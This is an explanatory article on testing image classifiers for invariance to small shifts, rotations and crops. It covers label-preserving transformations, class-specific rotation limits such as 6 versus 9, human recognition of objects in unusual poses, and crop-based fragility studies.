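# Small translations, rotations and crops as invariance tests for image classifiers

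## What an invariance test asks of an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one name from a fixed list, such as "Tibetan terrier" or "school bus". An invariance test compares its answer for a picture with its answer for the same picture after a small geometric change, such as a shift of a few pixels or a turn of a few degrees. If the picture still shows the same thing but the answers differ, the classifier has failed on that picture. Researchers run these tests because a camera rarely frames an object the same way twice, and because classifiers with excellent benchmark scores have failed them far more often than most people in the field expected.

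Nearly all image classifiers today are neural networks, which are long sequences of simple arithmetic operations. Training on labelled examples sets the adjustable numbers in these operations. Each name the network can give a picture is a class, and the class people have given the picture is its label. The network computes one score per class for each picture and answers with the class that scores highest. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test pictures on which that answer matches the label, regardless of how far the top score is ahead of the others. If the top two scores are 0.31 for "Tibetan terrier" and 0.30 for "Lhasa apso", a similar breed, a slight change to the picture can change the answer.

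Most of the research uses three image datasets. MNIST has 70,000 grey-scale scans of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten everyday classes such as ships, dogs and trucks. The version of ImageNet that most classification studies use has about 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs, in many sizes and 1,000 classes.

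### Four changes to one photograph

Suppose a photograph, 500 pixels wide and 375 high, shows a Tibetan terrier on a lawn, a little to the left of the middle. Translation moves everything by the same distance. If the picture shifts ten pixels to the right, the dog moves with it, some lawn disappears at the right edge and an empty strip opens at the left. Rotation turns the picture about its centre. Rescaling makes the dog larger or smaller. Cropping keeps a rectangle and discards the rest. Cropping can also translate the picture, because moving the cutting window ten pixels to the left puts the dog ten pixels further right in the result.

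A single formula covers rotation and translation together. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measure a pixel's position $(u, v)$ from the centre of the image, turn it by an angle $\theta$ and then shift it by $(\delta u, \delta v)$:

$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v$$

If an image is rotated 10 degrees about its centre, a pixel that was 100 places to the right of the centre ends up at about (98.5, 17.4). This position falls between pixels, so the software has to estimate values for the new grid.

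Ordinary benchmark tests already make two of these changes to each image. A network expects input of one size, typically 224 by 224 pixels, so the usual ImageNet preparation resizes the photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels and then cuts out the central 224-pixel square. The terrier photograph shrinks to 341 by 256. The crop then removes 16 rows each from the top and bottom and 58 or 59 columns from each side, leaving about 57 percent of the picture. If the dog's muzzle was within about 85 pixels of the left edge of the original, the crop removes it.

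A window of that size fits into the resized photograph in 33 × 118 = 3,894 positions, and top-1 accuracy reflects only the central one. The other positions show the same dog, and the benchmark uses the central one by convention. A test that moves the window by a few pixels therefore only examines the neighbours of a conventional choice. Image preparation varies from model to model (some networks take 299-pixel input), so a tester needs to know which preparation the model's published accuracy assumes.

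### The condition and its premise

Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for the image, $T$ for a transformation and $S$ for the set of transformations that the tester allows. The classifier passes on $x$ if

$$f(T(x)) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } T \text{ in } S.$$

The tester must judge what to include in $S$ before running the classifier. Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of roughly 10 percent of the image size in each direction, or 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels on 299-pixel ImageNet images. They kept the range small so the images would still look alike to a person, but conceded that "looking alike" is extraordinarily hard to define rigorously because a definition would have to capture human perception. *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* (2018) describes the transformations more loosely, as changes that can be expected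 under realistic imaging conditions and that don't alter the image's content.

There is also a way to avoid fixing $S$ in advance. Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, searched for the smallest transformation that changes the answer, and used its size as the invariance score of that image:

$$\Delta(x; f) = \min_{T} \frac{d(e, T)}{\lVert x \rVert} \quad \text{subject to } f(T(x)) \neq f(x)$$

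Here $e$ is the identity transformation and $\lVert x \rVert$ measures the overall intensity of the image. Rotations in degrees and translations in pixels can't be added directly, so the distance $d$ sums the small changes in the image's appearance along the shortest path from the original to the transformed version. A higher score means a more robust classifier. The score is less reliable when the smallest transformation that changes the classifier's answer is large, because the transformed image may then show something else.

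An invariance test checks whether a classifier gives an image $x$ and its transformed version $T(x)$ the same label, for every transformation $T$ in a set $S$. It does not check whether the label is correct, so a program that answered "Tibetan terrier" for every image would pass for any $S$. A change of label therefore counts as a fault only if $x$ and $T(x)$ have the same true class. A transformation that keeps the true class the same is called label-preserving.

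An invariance test assumes that a transformation $T$ leaves an image's true class unchanged. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, make this premise explicit with a labeling oracle, a hypothetical function $\mathcal{O}$ that returns the true class of any image, or a "garbage class" for images that nobody could label. The premise is then $\mathcal{O}(T(x)) = \mathcal{O}(x)$. It is plausible for a photo of a terrier on a lawn rotated by ten degrees. It fails if the photo is shifted so far that only lawn remains, or if a handwritten 6 is rotated by 180 degrees, which makes it a 9.

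### Changed answers and unchanged ones

A prediction flip is a change in the classifier's first-choice class after a transformation. A flip can be correct if the transformation changed the true class, as when a 6 is rotated into a 9 and the classifier now answers "9". If the true class stayed the same, at least one of the two answers is wrong, but it need not be the second. For example, a classifier might call a terrier a Lhasa apso and then label it correctly after a one-pixel shift.

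The opposite fault, in which the class changes but the classifier keeps its answer, is easier to miss because the equation still holds. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), an early paper on this fault, treats insensitivity to meaningful changes as much a weakness as oversensitivity to meaningless ones. Tramèr and colleagues then turned an MNIST 3 into a 5 by altering 20 pixels, and classifiers made robust to small pixel changes still answered "3".

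Their most telling case was a classifier with a mathematical guarantee. For 87 percent of the MNIST test images, no change of up to 0.4 in each pixel's brightness (on a scale from 0 to 1) could alter its correct answer. Tramèr and colleagues made images within that limit that a panel of people saw as a different digit. The classifier agreed with the people on 60 percent of the images made by an automated method. It agreed on 12 percent of those made by hand, about what guessing among ten digits would give. The guarantee was mathematically sound, but it rested on the false assumption that changes within the limit never change the digit.

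These were edits to pixels, not rotations or shifts, but the same reasoning applies. If $S$ is too wide, a perfect result on the invariance test is a defect. No formula settles the right width. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance measure that always ranked same-class images as closer than images of another class would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Their own method for constructing these images assumes in advance that small rotations and translations preserve the label. That seems fair, but someone still has to look at the images to find out how far they can be rotated or shifted before the label changes.

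### Invariance and equivariance

Invariance means that the output stays the same when the input is transformed, while equivariance means that the output changes in a way that the transformation alone determines. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, write equivariance as $f(\rho_x(g)\,x) = \rho_y(g)\,f(x)$, where $g$ is a transformation such as a quarter turn, $\rho_x(g)$ is its effect on the input and $\rho_y(g)$ is its effect on the output. Invariance is the special case in which $\rho_y(g)$ leaves the output unchanged.

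Schlesinger and colleagues' simplest example is an edge filter, a small calculation that responds where brightness changes from left to right. Rotating the image by a half turn also rotates the filter's output and switches its sign. The filter is therefore not invariant, but each output completely determines the other. They confirmed this by running the filter on all 65,536 black-and-white images of 4 by 4 pixels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the information shared by the outputs before and after rotation was 1 for a half turn but only 0.195 for a quarter turn, because the filter then responds to different edges.

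Whether a model should be invariant or equivariant depends on its output. A program that draws an outline around a dog should be equivariant, because the outline should move with the dog. A classifier's final answer should be invariant, because a class name has no position. Both properties can occur inside a network. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) describes how a network can learn features that stay the same under a transformation, or groups of features that swap activations under it, as when rotating an edge activates the detector for a neighbouring angle.

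### Full and partial invariance

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) distinguish full from partial translation invariance. A fully invariant system gives the same output for any pattern and its shifted copy, while a partially invariant one does so only for patterns that are in its training set or similar to those in it. Their example of partial invariance is a support vector machine trained on shifted copies of its examples, which is invariant to shifts of those examples but not necessarily to shifts of other patterns.

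One example of a fully shift-invariant classifier is one that uses only an image's power spectrum, which records how strongly each pattern of stripes, coarse or fine, occurs in the image but not where. Moving a terrier around on a plain background leaves the power spectrum unchanged. Rotating the whole image by 180 degrees also leaves it unchanged, so the classifier would have an unwanted invariance to half turns and could not tell a handwritten 6 from the same 6 upside down.

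The distinction matters when someone disputes a failed test. If a tester shrinks the terrier photograph, places it on a black background and finds that a one-pixel shift changes the answer, the model's developer can object that training never included such pictures. Azulay and Weiss raise this objection against their own experiments and reply, in effect, that the networks are then at best partially invariant. Whether that is good enough depends on how closely the pictures the classifier is used on will resemble the training pictures. Azulay and Weiss also warn that enforcing full invariance may reduce accuracy on datasets where photographers tend to center the subject, because position then helps identify it. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, similarly distinguish "trained" invariance, which covers new members of a class at positions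 familiar from training, from "online" invariance, which extends to new positions. They attribute part of the field's overconfidence to confusion between the two.

### Where the expectation came from

Overconfidence about shift invariance goes back to respectable work. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) described a network modelled on the visual system of vertebrates, in which two types of cell alternate. Each S-cell detects one feature in one place, and a plane of S-cells repeats the same detector across the image. A C-cell responds if any S-cell in a small neighbourhood does, so it stays active when the feature shifts slightly. After three rounds, each final cell covers the entire input. Fukushima simulated the network on a grid of 16 by 16 pixels, showing it each of the digits 0 to 4 twenty times, and reported that position did not affect the final response at all, nor did slight changes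 in shape or size.

Fukushima's demonstration was modest, using five clean digits, and with ten digits the network worked only after careful adjustment. He also moved the digits around at random during training, so the simulation alone cannot show whether the invariance is full or partial. He noted, though, that learning is generally easier when the digits stay in one place.

Convolutional networks, the dominant image classifiers of the 2010s, inherited the design. Convolution applies one small filter at every position, so when the image shifts, the map of responses shifts too. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) note in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* that this holds "barring boundary and sampling effects". Pooling then summarises neighbouring responses. Kainz explains in *Deep Learning*, a set of university lecture slides, that when the image shifts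 a little, the largest value in a small window usually stays the same. If the last step sums each map over all positions, a shift only reorders the terms, so the output should not change. Azulay and Weiss prove this for networks whose filters advance one pixel at a time, but the proof does not apply to practical networks, which skip positions to save computation. Training gave another reason to expect invariance, because it cuts a random crop from each photograph and so presents the same dog at many positions and sizes.

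Measurements from 2015 onward showed that small transformations can change a classifier's answer. Fawzi and Frossard tested small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. For images of average or below-average invariance, a person could hardly tell the original from the transformed version that changed the network's answer. They also found that accuracy is a poor guide to invariance, since going from two layers to three lowered the error only from 25.0 to 22.7 percent but raised the invariance score strongly. Azulay and Weiss later found that, on far larger ImageNet networks, shifting the image by one pixel could change the answer in up to 30 percent of cases.

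Those networks are now outdated, but training on transformed images is still the common way to make a network invariant. In October 2026, Schlesinger and colleagues reported that this training usually makes networks treat an image and its transformed copy more consistently, across several architectures and tasks. It does not guarantee that a given network is invariant, so the only way to know is to test that network.

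## Deciding which rotations keep the class

The right range of angles for a rotation test differs from class to class. A photograph of a starfish still looks ordinary after a rotation of 100 degrees, but a handwritten 6 rotated that far is closer to a 9 than to a 6. The tester therefore needs a set of allowed transformations for each class instead of one set $S$.

Mahan, Kvinge and Doster (2021), in *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs*, proposed training classifiers with a separate range of rotations for each class, because spiders appear at many orientations while people seldom see a dog upside down. A range that suits spiders is therefore too wide for dogs. Their classifier has no label for a new image, so it first predicts the class from the unrotated image and then applies the range for that class. A tester has the label and should use it to look up the range, because a 6 that the classifier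 mistakes for a 0 would otherwise get the range of a 0, which is a full turn.

### Classes that are rotated copies of each other

A 9 is, near enough, a 6 turned by 180 degrees. If a tester allows turns of up to 90 degrees for both digits, then a 6 turned 90 degrees clockwise and a 9 turned 90 degrees anticlockwise are the same picture. The test demands the answer "6" for that picture in one case and "9" in the other, and no classifier can give both. The same goes for any two classes that look alike after a turn of $\alpha$ degrees, so the largest turn $t$ that the tester allows in either direction must satisfy

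$$t < \frac{\alpha}{2} - s$$

where $s$ is the tilt that the images already have before anybody rotates them. Handwriting slants and hand-held cameras tilt, and both use up part of the range.

In a plain typeface, M and W, d and p, b and q, and n and u are all half-turn pairs, so their limit is 90 degrees minus the slant. The limit is 45 degrees for some capitals, because N becomes Z and a round C becomes a U after a quarter turn. British and German roads use blue disc signs with a white arrow. An arrow pointing up means straight on and an arrow pointing right means turn right, which again gives a limit of 45 degrees. But an arrow pointing diagonally down to the right means "keep right", and it is only 45 degrees from "turn right", so the limit is 22.5 degrees for a classifier that has to tell those two apart.

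These limits depend on the classes as well as the images. A classifier that only separates digits from letters can be tested with a 6 at any angle, because a 9 is also a digit. The limits also assume that nothing else in the image shows which way is up. Pool balls, for example, have a line under the 6 and the 9 to show their orientation. If a tester rotates a whole street photograph by 90 degrees, a person can tell from the sideways signpost that the sign's meaning hasn't changed, but a tight crop of the disc alone lacks that clue.

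Mahan and colleagues rotated MNIST digits by random angles, using the full circle for eight of the digits but at most 45 degrees either way for 6 and 9. A training procedure that learned a single range for all ten digits arrived at about 119 degrees either way. Their class-specific version learned a range of about 45 degrees for 6 and 9 and wider ranges for the other digits. They then tested both classifiers on a single test image of a 6, rotated to 32 angles around the circle. Past 90 degrees, the class-specific classifier switched from "6" to "9", while the classifier with the shared range often still predicted "6".

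The prediction switched at 90 degrees, in line with the half-angle rule. That switch is correct, and the other classifier's steady "6" is an error of excessive invariance. On test digits rotated in the same way as the training digits, the class-specific version scored slightly higher, at 97.49 percent against 96.90 percent. The evidence for the 90-degree switch is limited to one image and one classifier, and Mahan and colleagues did not ask people what they saw.

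### Images with no natural upright

Satellite photographs, microscope images of tissue and images of galaxies keep their class at any rotation, so the allowed range is the full circle. A test that stops at 30 degrees leaves out most of that range. Satellite cameras look down, and putting north at the top is a mapmaking convention. Tissue slices land on the slide at arbitrary angles, and galaxies appear at every orientation. Mahan and colleagues give overhead images as their example of a class that is invariant to rotation. The same reasoning applies to tissue and galaxies, but this is an inference rather than a measured result.

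If a label names a direction, such as the heading of a runway, every rotation changes it. A rotation that keeps the class may still change the classifier's prediction. For example, a network trained on north-up images from northern Europe has mostly seen midday shadows that fall towards the top of the picture. If its prediction for a forest changes when the image is rotated, that is a real failure, because the correct label is still forest.

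### Everyday objects and what people make of them

A terrier is still a terrier at any angle, so in principle the range for everyday objects is also the full circle. But people may not recognise the object at some angles, and a label means little if nobody can tell it from the image.

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, tested this with greyscale ImageNet photographs turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The photographs came from 16 broad categories, such as dog, clock, oven and truck, none of which becomes another when turned. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by visual noise to stop the viewer from processing it further. The viewer then had 1.5 seconds to click on a category. Five or six people each did 1,280 trials, 20 per category at each angle, and nobody saw the same photograph twice. Three networks of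 the time, VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, classified the same kind of images. People were more accurate than the networks on rotated images, and Geirhos and colleagues count rotation among the distortions where the margin was larger.

That result alone can't show whether the turned photographs were a fair test of the networks. In the same study, Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on one distortion at a time, and these networks beat people by a wide margin on the distortion they had trained on. So the turned photographs evidently still held enough information to name the object.

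Quarter turns are a special case because they only rearrange the pixels, and the four angles are far apart. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, covered a much wider set of orientations. They rendered three-dimensional models of 51 objects, including a canoe, a violin and a corkscrew, in 180 random rotations each. They used EfficientNet, a strong image classifier from 2020, to help pick the poses. For each object they kept the upright view, a rotated view that EfficientNet named correctly and, where there was one, a rotated view that it got wrong, for 147 images in all. The viewer chose between the correct name and a wrong one that EfficientNet had ranked highly, so guessing scores 50 percent.

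Twenty-four people took part. Half saw each image for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, followed by noise, and then all of them saw the same images again with no time limit. Five image classifiers and seven systems that take both images and text did the same task. The percentages below are shares of correct choices.

| Viewer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
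| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |

With no time limit, people recognized rotated objects as accurately as upright ones, taking two seconds on average. Their accuracy dropped considerably when they saw the objects only briefly. The systems in the table date from 2024 or earlier. Gemini scored close to humans, though Ollikka and colleagues caution that the 3D models were available online and may have been in Gemini's training data.

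Choosing images that fooled EfficientNet tilted the comparison somewhat against other networks. The five classifiers averaged 80 percent on the poses that EfficientNet had got right and 54 percent on those it had got wrong. But even on the poses it had got right, the best of the five reached only 82 percent, while people were nearly perfect. Offering two names also made the task easier for people, who could look again at a strange shape and ask whether it was a stretcher or a matchstick. Their score of 98.9 percent therefore measures whether people can confirm a label, not whether they would come up with it unprompted. An invariance test mostly needs confirmation, because the tester already has a label and wants to know if it still fits.

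How much time people should get depends on the aim. The 150-millisecond figure is more relevant for comparing people with networks on equal terms, because the noise shown after a brief image cuts off processing that a network with a single forward pass has no counterpart for. The untimed figure is more relevant for deciding whether a rotated image still belongs to its class, because people don't label photographs under a time limit.

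None of this gives a curve of recognition against angle. Ollikka and colleagues explain that such a curve is hard to get for real objects because someone who has seen a violin at one angle finds it easier to recognise at the next, so each person can see each object only once. Timing studies come closer. Ollikka and colleagues cite Pierre Jolicoeur's 1985 experiments, in which the time people took to name a sketch of an everyday object was proportional to how far the sketch was turned from upright. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, describe the same result as linear in the angle. This evidence suggests that recognition gets steadily harder as the angle increases, without a point at which an object suddenly becomes unrecognisable.

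### Odd poses and fair questions

The best-known demonstration of networks failing on rotated objects is an older study, *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018). It placed 3D models of 30 objects, mostly vehicles and street furniture, in front of a virtual camera and tested Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, on the images. With random positions, distances and rotations, the classifier was right on 3.09 percent of the images for the median object. It was right on 83 percent of the images from ordinary viewpoints, so artificial-looking renderings do not explain the failures.

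They also started from poses that the classifier got right and changed one thing at a time. In 100 random tries per setting, the smallest turn about a single axis that caused an error had a median of 8 to 10 degrees. This doesn't mean that every turn of 10 degrees causes an error. Still, for the median object, between 69 and 83 percent of the random turns about one axis led to a wrong answer.

Alcorn and colleagues seem to hold two views on whether those images should keep their label. They argue that the odd poses come from known classes and so should be labelled correctly, and they show real photographs of overturned school buses to prove that such poses occur. In their discussion, they also call the task of assigning an arbitrary pose to a class "ill-posed". Both views can be right about different images. An overturned bus that fills the frame is plainly a bus. But the random draws also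 included distant objects, and the classifier's correct answers cluster at short distances, so some of the remaining 97 percent may show a bus that a person couldn't identify either. The 3.09 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how often the classifier fails on images that keep their class. The figure of 8 to 10 degrees is a better guide, because each search began from an image that the classifier had already recognised.

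Turning a 3D object is also a different test from turning a photograph. Turning the object can hide the side that identifies it, while turning the photograph hides only what falls outside the frame. Ollikka and colleagues found that many of the views people got wrong at 40 milliseconds had the object's long axis pointing towards the viewer. People's scores on odd poses should therefore understate how well they cope with a turned photograph, although a few objects, including a parachute, were hard for people after a turn in the picture plane alone. According to Ollikka and colleagues' summary of Abbas and Deny's results, networks trained on rotated images did well on turns in the picture plane but still struggled with turns in depth. The networks did worst at 90 degrees from the usual pose, whichever axis the turn was about.

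### Learning the range from data

Someone with a thousand classes will not want to set a thousand ranges by hand. Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, devised a method called Augerino that finds the range during training. The classifier averages the outputs of a network $f_w$ over rotations $R_\phi$ by angles drawn evenly from $[-\theta, \theta]$, and training adjusts the limit $\theta$ together with the network's weights $w$. The quantity that training makes as small as possible is

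$$L_x(\theta, w) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim U[-\theta, \theta]}\, \ell\big(f_w(R_\phi x)\big) - \lambda\, \theta^2$$

where $\ell$ measures how wrong the answer is and $\lambda$ sets the size of a small reward for a wide range. Without that reward $\theta$ would have no reason to grow, since turning the images never makes the training examples easier to fit. With it, $\theta$ grows for as long as turning costs nothing and stops where the errors start to rise, for instance where a 6 begins to pass for a 9.

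Benton and colleagues tested Augerino, which learns how far to rotate images, on pictures of Mario and Iggy, two video game characters. The four classes were each character upright and each upside down, and every picture was tilted by up to 45 degrees from one of these positions. Augerino learned a range of about 45 degrees, whether it started with a range that was too wide or too narrow. On photographs of faces where the label was the angle of tilt, the range shrank to 0.003 radians, less than a fifth of a degree, so the images were left almost unrotated.

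Augerino found a limit of 45 degrees because upright Mario turns into upside-down Mario at 90 degrees and the training pictures were already tilted by up to 45. The remaining rotation is $\alpha/2 - s$ from the rule above, with $\alpha = 180$ and $s = 45$. Mahan and colleagues' 45 degrees for the 6 and the 9 fits the same formula, since their digits had the same tilt. A limit of 45 degrees would therefore be too strict for a perfectly upright 6, and a range learned on upright digits would be too lenient for slanted ones.

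The main weakness of a learned range is that it reflects the training set. Benton and colleagues ran Augerino on a version of MNIST in which every digit, including 6 and 9, had been rotated by any angle and kept its old label. It learned the full circle of rotations and reached 98.9 percent accuracy. Sixes and nines make up about a fifth of MNIST, so a network that couldn't tell a rotated 6 from a 9 would get about half of them wrong and could not score much above 90 percent. The network must have used other features to tell them apart, perhaps the straighter stem of a handwritten 9. The full circle is right for that dataset but would cause serious errors in reading house numbers.

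Photographer bias is the tendency of dataset photographs to show objects centred, upright and at a typical size, and its effect on the learned range is unclear. Mahan and colleagues describe their method as learning the range in which dogs and cats appear, which implies that upright photographs would lead to a narrow range. But in their formula the range stops growing only when errors rise, and an upside-down dog conflicts with no other class, so the range could still be wide. Their second experiment gives some support to each view. They tilted the digits by different amounts and did not tilt the 0 at all. The range for 0 still came out large, as did those for 1 and 8, so a lack of tilted examples was not enough to keep it narrow. However, the shared range for all digits fell from 119 degrees in the first experiment to 54 degrees in the second, where the training digits were turned less.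 The shared range also scored slightly better than the class-specific ones in the second experiment, 98.55 percent against 98.18.

A learned range can be too narrow because the photographs were all upright, or too wide because the dataset lacks the class that the turned image would fall into. For example, nothing in a dataset with 6s and no 9s discourages a half turn. The outcome also depends on the details of the method. Benton and colleagues found that the size of the reward hardly mattered. However, *Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers* (2022) reports that a related method, AugNet, also recovered the 45 degrees in the Mario and Iggy test, but failed to recover that angle when its reward term was replaced with Augerino's.

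A learned range also does not guarantee invariance within it. If $\theta$ is 90 degrees, the classifier averages an upright image over turns from −90 to 90, and the same image turned by 90 degrees over turns from 0 to 180. The two averages can differ. Benton and colleagues observe that in practice training brings them close, but the network still needs to be tested. The learned range is most useful for finding classes to examine more closely, such as a digit whose range is much narrower than those of other digits.

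### Is 30 degrees small?

Engstrom and colleagues scaled their shifts to image size but used the same 30-degree rotation limit for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Whether a 30-degree rotation is small enough to keep an image's class depends on the other classes in the dataset.

A limit of 30 degrees looks sound for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. People recognise objects at far larger angles, and a dog on a lawn that slopes by 30 degrees is still obviously a dog, so a change in the predicted class within this range counts as a real failure. The limit is nearly as safe for MNIST, since 30 degrees is well short of the 90 at which a 6 and a 9, turned in opposite directions, look alike. The main risk is confusing 7 with 1. A 7 with a slanting stem, turned 30 degrees anticlockwise, has an upright stem and a short stroke falling away to the left, which is how many Europeans write a 1. Mahan and colleagues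 found that their method gave the 7 an unexpectedly narrow range and could not say why. The resemblance to 1 is a possible reason, though nobody seems to have checked it.

A 30-degree limit is too loose for arrow signs and stricter than necessary for satellite images. A "turn right" arrow rotated 30 degrees clockwise is 30 degrees from its original direction but only 15 degrees from "keep right". Some defenses also add to the tilt. One that Engstrom and colleagues tried rotates copies of each incoming image by up to 15 more degrees and takes a vote, so the network may receive an image tilted by 45 degrees. That tilt doesn't change the class of a dog photograph, but it puts a "straight on" arrow halfway to "turn right".

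The limits in the table below are all set by convention as fractions of $\alpha$, the rotation in degrees that turns one class into another. The safe range ends at a quarter of $\alpha$, which leaves room for images that were already tilted. The doubtful range runs from there to three quarters of $\alpha$, and people should check those images before counting a changed prediction as a failure. Beyond that, the correct label is the other class, so a classifier that keeps its original prediction is wrong. Angles are measured from upright in either direction, though a sign or letter may turn into another class in only one direction.

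| Class | Safe | Doubtful | Class-changing | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 9 | up to 45° | 45–135° | 135–180° | Switch near 90° measured on one image and one classifier by Mahan and colleagues; the rest is judgement |
| 7, where 1 is also a class | up to 15° | 15–45° | none certain | Judgement |
| M and W, d and p, b and q, n and u | up to 45° | 45–135° | 135–180° | Judgement |
| N and Z, C and U | up to 22° | 22–67° | 67–90° | Judgement |
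| Arrows for straight on, left and right | up to 22° | 22–67° | 67–90° | Judgement |
| "Turn right" where "keep right" is also a class | up to 11° | 11–34° | 34–45° | Judgement |
| Satellite, tissue and galaxy images | any angle | none | none, unless the label names a direction | Judgement |
| Everyday objects, viewer has time | any angle | none | none | Measured on 51 objects in unusual poses by Ollikka and colleagues, with two names to choose from |
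| Everyday objects, seen at a glance | up to 30° | 30–180° | none | Loss of accuracy in unusual poses measured by Ollikka and colleagues; the 30° limit is judgement |
| Faces labelled by their angle of tilt | none | none | any turn | Learned range of under 0.2° measured by Benton and colleagues |

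## Keeping the object in the frame when shifting and cropping

Rotating a photograph keeps its middle in view at any angle, but shifting or cropping it can remove the object and make the test invalid. For example, a crop from a photograph of a terrier might show only the lawn next to the dog.

A crop can also keep the object but lose the part that identifies its class. ImageNet has separate classes for African and Indian elephants, which differ most visibly in their ears, so a crop that removes the head still shows an elephant but not its species. Violins and cellos are also separate classes, and a close crop of the strings removes the player, whose size relative to the instrument would have shown which one it was.

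Sometimes a crop leaves only a part of the object that has its own class. ImageNet includes both "sports car" and "car wheel", so cropping a picture of a sports car to its front wheel changes the correct label from the first to the second. The size of the shift or crop therefore isn't enough to determine whether the label still applies. A shift or crop of ten pixels may not matter for a dog in the middle of the picture but may remove too much of a bird at the edge, so the tester has to know where the object is.

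### How often random crops miss the object

The best measurements come from training, where the network usually sees a random resized crop of each photograph, a region cut out at random and enlarged to the input size. The region can cover from 8 to 100 percent of the photograph's area. In the terrier photograph of 500 by 375 pixels, the smallest square region is about 122 pixels wide and could easily contain only lawn, but the training label would still be "Tibetan terrier".

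Yun, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Re-labeling ImageNet*, drew 100 such crops from each of the 50,000 validation photographs and compared them with the bounding boxes, the rectangles that mark the labelled object. They estimate that 8 percent of the crops don't overlap the box at all. Only 23.5 percent had an intersection over union above 50 percent, meaning that the area the crop and the box share is more than half of the area they cover together.

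The 23.5 percent figure overstates the problem, because intersection over union can be low even when a crop contains the whole object. For example, a crop of 224 by 224 pixels that contains all of a 60 by 60 pixel object has an intersection over union of only 7 percent, since the crop is so much larger than the object. The 8 percent figure is more useful, but it probably undercounts spoiled labels because it leaves out crops that show only a small part of the object, such as a paw.

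An 8 percent miss rate is high for a test that searches for failures. If a tester drew ten random resized crops per photograph and the misses were spread evenly, 57 percent of photographs would yield at least one crop without the object. The actual share is lower because the misses must cluster in photographs with small objects near the edge. But a search for changed answers is most likely to succeed on crops without the object, and each changed answer would be counted as the classifier's error.

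In *DeiT III*, Touvron, Cord and Jégou (2022) show random resized crops that miss the labelled object. One crop of a zebra photograph contains no zebra, and three crops of a train photograph contain no train, yet the network would still be trained to label them "zebra" and "train". They compared this method with a gentler one, which resizes the photograph until its shorter side matches the network's input, pads the edges by four pixels and takes a square crop at a random position along the width. The gentler crops cover much more of the photograph, so they are more likely to include the labelled object.

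Which method trained better depended on the amount of data. On the usual ImageNet, a small vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a set of patches) lost 0.9 points of top-1 accuracy without random resized crops. On a version about ten times larger, the gentler crops worked better. Touvron and colleagues explain that the harsher crops keep a network from overfitting a small dataset, which is less of a risk with a large one. Harsh crops can therefore be useful in training even though they leave some images with the wrong label. That benefit doesn't apply to a test, so cropping to between 8 and 100 percent of the image's area is a poor default for one.

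Training on random crops also lowers accuracy for some classes even though it raises average accuracy, as Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) found in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*. Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, traced much of the harm to classes that overlap.

If a network is repeatedly trained on crops that show a wheel but are labeled "sports car", it may learn to answer "sports car" for a photograph labeled "car wheel". A tester who finds predictions flipping between these two classes has to look at the crop before deciding which answer is right.

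### The smallest crop that people recognise

Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, looked for the point at which people stop recognising a cropped object. They showed people a full object and, if at least half named it correctly, tried smaller crops. They kept cutting down each crop that people still recognised until people recognised none of the next smaller ones. They call the last recognisable crop a minimal image. It may measure only ten pixels by ten, and a slight change in its position or size makes recognition drop sharply. The search needed thousands of participants, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Less than Meets the Eye*.

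These results rule out a simple rule such as "keep at least 80 percent of the object". People can name an object from a small crop that shows the right part, then fail when the crop gets slightly smaller. A classifier whose answer changes at the same point has done no worse than a person.

Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether networks have such cliffs too. They used three networks, VGG-16, Inception and ResNet, and 500 ImageNet validation photographs from ten broad categories, including dogs, boats and furniture. Each network classified every square region of a given size in each photograph, after the region was enlarged to the network's input size. An answer counted as correct if the true class was among the network's five highest-scoring classes. A region counted as fragile if moving it by one pixel, or making its side two pixels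 shorter, changed whether the network's answer was correct.

Fragile regions turned up at every size. When the region's side was 80 percent of the photograph's shorter side, almost one region in 50 was fragile for ResNet, the worst of the three networks. When it was 20 percent, almost four in 50 were. (Srivastava and colleagues call this eight times as many, but their own fractions give four times.) Regions that already measured 224 pixels and needed no resizing gave the same result, so enlargement did not cause the fragility.

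These counts use a lenient definition, under which a region qualifies if one neighbouring region changes the outcome. A region more closely matches a human minimal image if every slightly smaller version of it changes the outcome. For ResNet, about one in 250 of the small regions met that condition.

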